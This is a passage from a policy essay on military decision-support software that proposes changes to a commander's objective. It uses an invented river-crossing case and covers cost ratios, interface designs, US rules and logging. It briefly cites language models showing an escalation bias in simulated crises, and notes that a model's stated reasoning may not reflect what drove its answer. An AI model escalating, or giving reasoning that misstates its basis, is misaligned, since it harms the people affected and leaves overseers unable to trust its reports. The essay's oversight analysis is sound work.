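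The largest omission is the value of the commander's own judgment, and part of that value is practical. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference may erode people's ability to make complex assessments themselves. Suppose that after a year of using proposals, commanders miss 55 percent of obsolete objectives when they have only highlights, and that proposals are unavailable one day in five. Proposals would then prevent 17 misses and cause 36 wrong changes, or about 2.1 wrong changes for each miss prevented. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential military skills.

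The calculation also counts every correct change as a success, regardless of how the commander reached it. With highlights alone, commanders correctly change 60 of the 100 obsolete objectives, having worked out the reason themselves. With proposals, they correctly change 85. Suppose that in 40 of those 85 cases the commander knew only that the software recommended the change. Effective authority requires the person to see what the decision depended on, so the number of changes made with effective authority falls from 60 to 45, even though the force pursues the right objective more often.

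Many people would accept that trade if it saved enough lives, and a soldier at the bridge might too. There is still a case for the 60, because a commander who understood the change can explain it to the troops who have to carry it out, adapt it when the situation shifts again, and answer for it afterward.

Finally, the calculation requires someone to decide which objectives were "sound" and how many casualties a mistake is worth. Those decisions belong to command, not the designer, and commanders should at least make the second one themselves.

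### When time is short

Proposals look most attractive when a commander has little time, and the researchers who ran the icing experiment would use commands for urgent problems such as a stall. But a proposal saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than working out the answer. Suppose a commander needs eight minutes to work out what the column's turn means. Reading a proposal takes one minute and checking it takes six, so the proposal saves one minute. A commander who skips the check saves seven minutes but will accept more wrong proposals, which raises the break-even ratio.

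In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that using AI for nuclear early warning might not give leaders more time to decide. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI expect faster detection to leave more of that time for the decision. Amoroso and colleagues reason that even a highly accurate system might produce a rare false alarm with catastrophic consequences, so leaders would have to verify each warning, which could use up all the time saved. They give no timings, so their argument makes a gain uncertain but does not rule one out.

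They call this time pressure inherent, because the missile's flight sets the deadline. They distinguish it from induced pressure, which a headquarters creates by making people keep up with its software. Their example of induced pressure is Israel's use of AI to generate targets in Gaza. They rely on press reports in which anonymous sources described spending about 20 seconds on a target and being judged by how many targets they produced. Kahn and colleagues doubt such reports, but a headquarters could easily create this pressure by counting approvals.

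The two kinds of time pressure call for different remedies. Staff can prepare for a deadline set by the enemy by agreeing on triggers and responses before the operation. If the headquarters sets the deadline, the commander can allow more time. Adding proposals to relieve this induced pressure could make it worse, because each one is another item to clear. Amoroso and colleagues recommend that designers slow the software down at points where people must make high-stakes judgments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants time for deliberation, and its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* points out that "tactical patience" is a recognized way to reduce civilian casualties.

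### Applying this to different commands

| Situation | Time to decide | Who may change the objective | Can the force undo a wrong change? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade at hour 20 | Up to 28 hours | Division commander | Probably not, if the enemy takes the bank | Display, with a prompt to ask the division |
| The same brigade, when the column will soon need its protection | 2 hours | Division commander | Probably not | Proposal to ask the division, with plans ready for either answer |
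| A battalion patrol that the brigade ordered | 1 hour | Brigade commander | Yes, by sending the patrol out again | Proposal to the brigade commander |
| A company that has lost contact | 10 minutes | Company commander may depart from the order and report later | Sometimes | Trigger agreed on beforehand, or a display that includes the purpose |
| A campaign across a whole region | Weeks | The regional commander or political leaders, depending on the objective | Rarely | Display, with options from a planning staff |

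The patrol is the best case for proposals. The brigade commander owns the objective, and a mistaken recall might leave a road unwatched for an hour, while a pointless patrol exposes soldiers to danger. Failing to recall a pointless patrol could easily do ten times as much harm as a mistaken recall, far above the ratio of 1.8.

The brigade commander has no authority to accept a proposal to abandon the crossing, so the 45 wrong proposals that brigade commanders would have accepted become requests to the division. If the division, which can see more of the plan, grants nine of them and every correct request, the break-even ratio falls from 1.8 to 0.36. At 15 minutes each, the 45 mistaken requests take more than 11 hours of the division's staff time. That is acceptable over 1,000 reviews but not in one night, when several brigades might be calling at once.

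Time matters less at higher levels of command, but most of the other conditions are worse. Regional objectives depend on politics, and they change so rarely that there are few cases from which to judge the software's reliability. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which advanced language models showed a marked bias toward escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. Software with this bias would tend to err toward escalation each time, and several headquarters using it could together escalate a war. The ICRC also says that users' responses to machine-generated analyses could start or avert conflicts.

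Choosing a design for the company is harder. Its commander may abandon the order without asking, and has little time to check a recommendation in ten minutes. The safest help is a trigger that the commander agreed on in advance. If nobody foresaw the situation, a proposal could well be better than a display if an exhausted lieutenant would otherwise do nothing.

### Designs in between

The software can show the change first and give its proposal only when the commander asks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this as one of three forms of "cognitive forcing", design features that make people think before they rely on advice. The other two had people answer before they saw the advice or wait for it to appear. In an online experiment, 199 people chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with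 showing a recommendation and an explanation at once. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

The drawback of waiting for a request is that a commander who sees no problem will not make one. If commanders requested proposals in a random half of reviews, the proposals would prevent 12.5 misses and cause 22.5 wrong changes, and the break-even ratio would still be 1.8. The button helps only if commanders press it more often when the objective has lapsed than when it has not.

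A question from the software can reach a commander who would not have asked for help. At hour 20, the software might ask, "The column is using another crossing. What does the division now need this one for?" Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested such questions in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. Those who received questions from an AI system spotted more flawed statements than those who received its explanations, even though the explanations were always right. A brigade commander's problem has no such clear answer, but the result suggests that people may reason better when the software leaves the last step of the reasoning to them. Answering takes time, though, and wording matters because a question like "Why is the brigade still here?" would in effect propose leaving.

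The software could also require the commander's own assessment before showing its proposal, as Talbert recommends for analysts. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In the invented example, this order might cut acceptance of wrong proposals from 50 to 30 percent but raise misses from 15 to 20 percent. The result would be 27 wrong changes and 20 prevented misses, or 1.35 wrong changes for each miss prevented, a modest improvement.

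The reluctance to consult a colleague is more worrying, because calling the division is the most useful thing the brigade commander can do. The commander's assessment form could include the question "What does the division say?"

The interface could also offer several proposals, including one to keep the current objective. Amoroso and colleagues draw on Daniel Kahneman's observation that people tend to treat what they can see as all there is. If the interface set out the option to stay at the crossing as fully as the option to move north, the user would at least see both. Offering several proposals would also avoid what the ICRC calls the "rubber stamp" trap, in which software merges many steps into one output and the user can only approve or reject it.

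Tim Miller develops this philosophy more fully as "evaluative AI". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that software should give evidence for and against each hypothesis, including those users propose, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. At the crossing, a commander could enter "keep one battalion at the bridge" and see the evidence on both sides. Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong outputs than they did with recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to ignore correct ones.

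That result is encouraging, although the participants were civilians doing a task with known answers. Reading evidence for four options takes longer than reading one recommendation. The software still selects the evidence, and it could list "keep the objective" beside three ways of abandoning it without presenting serious evidence for keeping it.

A headquarters can have a planning cell, a small group of staff officers, check proposals before they reach the commander. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with varied expertise. A cell would restore some of these checks. An officer who knew about supplies might spot that the brigade lacked the fuel to move north, and one with access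 to the division's plans might know about the deception.

A cell takes people and time, and it can filter what reaches the commander. If it rejected a proposal and said nothing, the commander might never learn that the column had turned. The display should therefore go straight to the commander while the proposal goes to the cell. No one should judge the cell by how many proposals it clears. Amoroso and colleagues expect people to hesitate before overriding software, because they would be blamed if the override went wrong but could blame the software if they had followed it.

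The last design locks the stated objective, so the software keeps planning for it until a named person changes it, and shows that person's name next to it. Anduril's Altius drones are a rough precedent. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says they can carry out a whole mission by themselves but reportedly still need an operator's consent to attack, a requirement built into both the system's design and its operating procedures.

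A lock would stop software from quietly ranking plans for the northern road while the order is still to hold the crossing. It would not help a commander who fails to notice that the order has lost its purpose. It could also do harm if the named person were dead or out of contact, because the brigade commander might rightly leave the crossing while the software would plan only for staying. The lock should restrict only the software. An officer who departs from an order could open it temporarily, and the software would record the departure and send it to the division as soon as the link returned.

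These designs can be combined. A brigade could lock the division's task, display the change, ask a question about it and show a proposal only when the commander presses a button. Each addition takes some of the commander's attention, so a headquarters would do well to add them one at a time, then try working without each to see which it misses.

### What the rules cover

American policy offers little guidance on choosing between these designs. The main rules, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, govern autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. They think policymakers wrongly assumed that such software preserves human judgment as long as a person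 makes the final decision, and therefore neglected it.

They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a specific person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage, the software would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review weapons. These are sensible measures for targeting, but they might not cover a recommendation to leave a river crossing, which names no target and may involve no attack. A rule about objectives would have to name the person accountable for each objective as well as for each engagement.

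On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. According to Just Security, the update was still pending on July 24. The deadline was September 3, and the Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 text, so readers may want to check for a newer version before relying on it.

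The memorandum requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That instruction could support a rule on who may change an objective, though it does not mention decision-support systems. The memorandum also addresses one of Wei and Shu's concerns about suppliers by requiring that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on.

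Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS would treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. The software would then face much more scrutiny, but a definition based on attacks could still exclude software that only helps choose objectives.

Congress has considered going further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon set policy for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. The policy would have to cover overriding the software, tracing its outputs, training its users and periodically reviewing approved systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this would include systems for operational planning, so the policy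 would probably apply to a proposal to give up the crossing. The Senate committee's version, as Liang describes it, is more specific about human supervision and manual control, but its record-keeping requirement concerns how systems select targets. In the summer, Liang thought its passage was uncertain.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses also told Congress on September 16 that approval may not be enough. Restrictions have a drawback too. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress should oversee these systems, but that the difficulty would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

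A headquarters can adopt the practical advice without a new directive. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use decision-support software, and prepare those forces to adjust its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. A commander might allow the software to propose objectives for patrols but not for the crossing, and turn off proposals entirely when the enemy is known to be sending false reports. The person at the screen should be able to see these settings, since someone who does not know that proposals are off may be reassured by their absence.

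CSET proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination and that units regularly renew their certification to use the software. The ICRC wants training to prepare people for varied situations and enemy deception, and Amoroso and colleagues want it to teach "reflective skepticism" as well as procedure. A useful exercise would give a commander ten changes, three of which undermine the objective, along with some wrong proposals and some missing alerts. Trainers could then see whether the commander distinguishes good proposals from bad ones or merely accepts fewer of both.

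The ICRC also says users must be able to understand and challenge an output, cross-check it against another source and disregard it. The brigade can cross-check the column's route by radio. A statement that the crossing "no longer supports the campaign" would be much harder to check, so designers should prefer claims that someone outside the software can confirm.

### What a log of objective changes should contain

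CSET recommends that each unit have a responsible AI officer who documents both flaws in the software and mistakes by its users. Such incident reports start when something has visibly gone wrong. A change of objective can go wrong without anyone noticing, so it needs a record every time. At the crossing, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective before and after, in words | Before: hold the crossing for 48 hours so that the column can pass. After: guard the northern road so that the column can pass. |
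| Objective as the software encodes it | Before: at least a 90 percent chance of keeping the crossing open. After: minimum for the road not yet set. |
| Who decided, and with what authority | The division commander, who owns the task, at the brigade commander's request |
| Facts behind the decision, with sources and times | Order diverting the column, received at hour 20; confirmed with the column by radio 15 minutes later |
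| What the software showed, and in what order | The failed assumption, then the commander's own assessment, then a proposal to move north |
| Options considered and rejected | Stay; leave one battalion behind, rejected for lack of troops |
| Reason, in the decision-maker's words | "The column needs us on the road more than the division needs this bank." |
| Software version and settings | Current version; proposals on; alert threshold as the brigade commander set it |
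| Who received the change | All four battalions and the neighboring brigade |
| When to look at it again | When the column passes, or if it turns back |

The software can fill in most of the entry, so the commander only has to supply a decision and one sentence. In an emergency, the commander can add the sentence later. Some reasons are too secret to write down at the brigade. If the division is keeping the crossing as part of a deception, the entry could record only that the division has reviewed the task and holds the reason.

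Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. This could help investigators, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. The log should also keep the data the model received and the options it rejected, so investigators can rerun the case with one fact changed and see whether the recommendation changes.

The log should also record refusals. If a commander dismissed four alerts about the column, the next shift needs to know that and why. Small adjustments that nobody regards as a change of objective belong in the log too, measured against the plan the commander originally approved.

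With enough log entries, headquarters could replace some of the invented numbers in the calculation with measured ones. They could count how often the software proposed a change, how often commanders accepted it, and how often a later review found the proposal wrong. One brigade would produce too few cases, so an army would have to pool logs from many. The miss rate would remain the hardest to measure, because a commander who never notices that an objective has lapsed makes no entry. To estimate it, reviewers would have to sample completed tasks, including successful ones, and ask when each stopped being worth doing.
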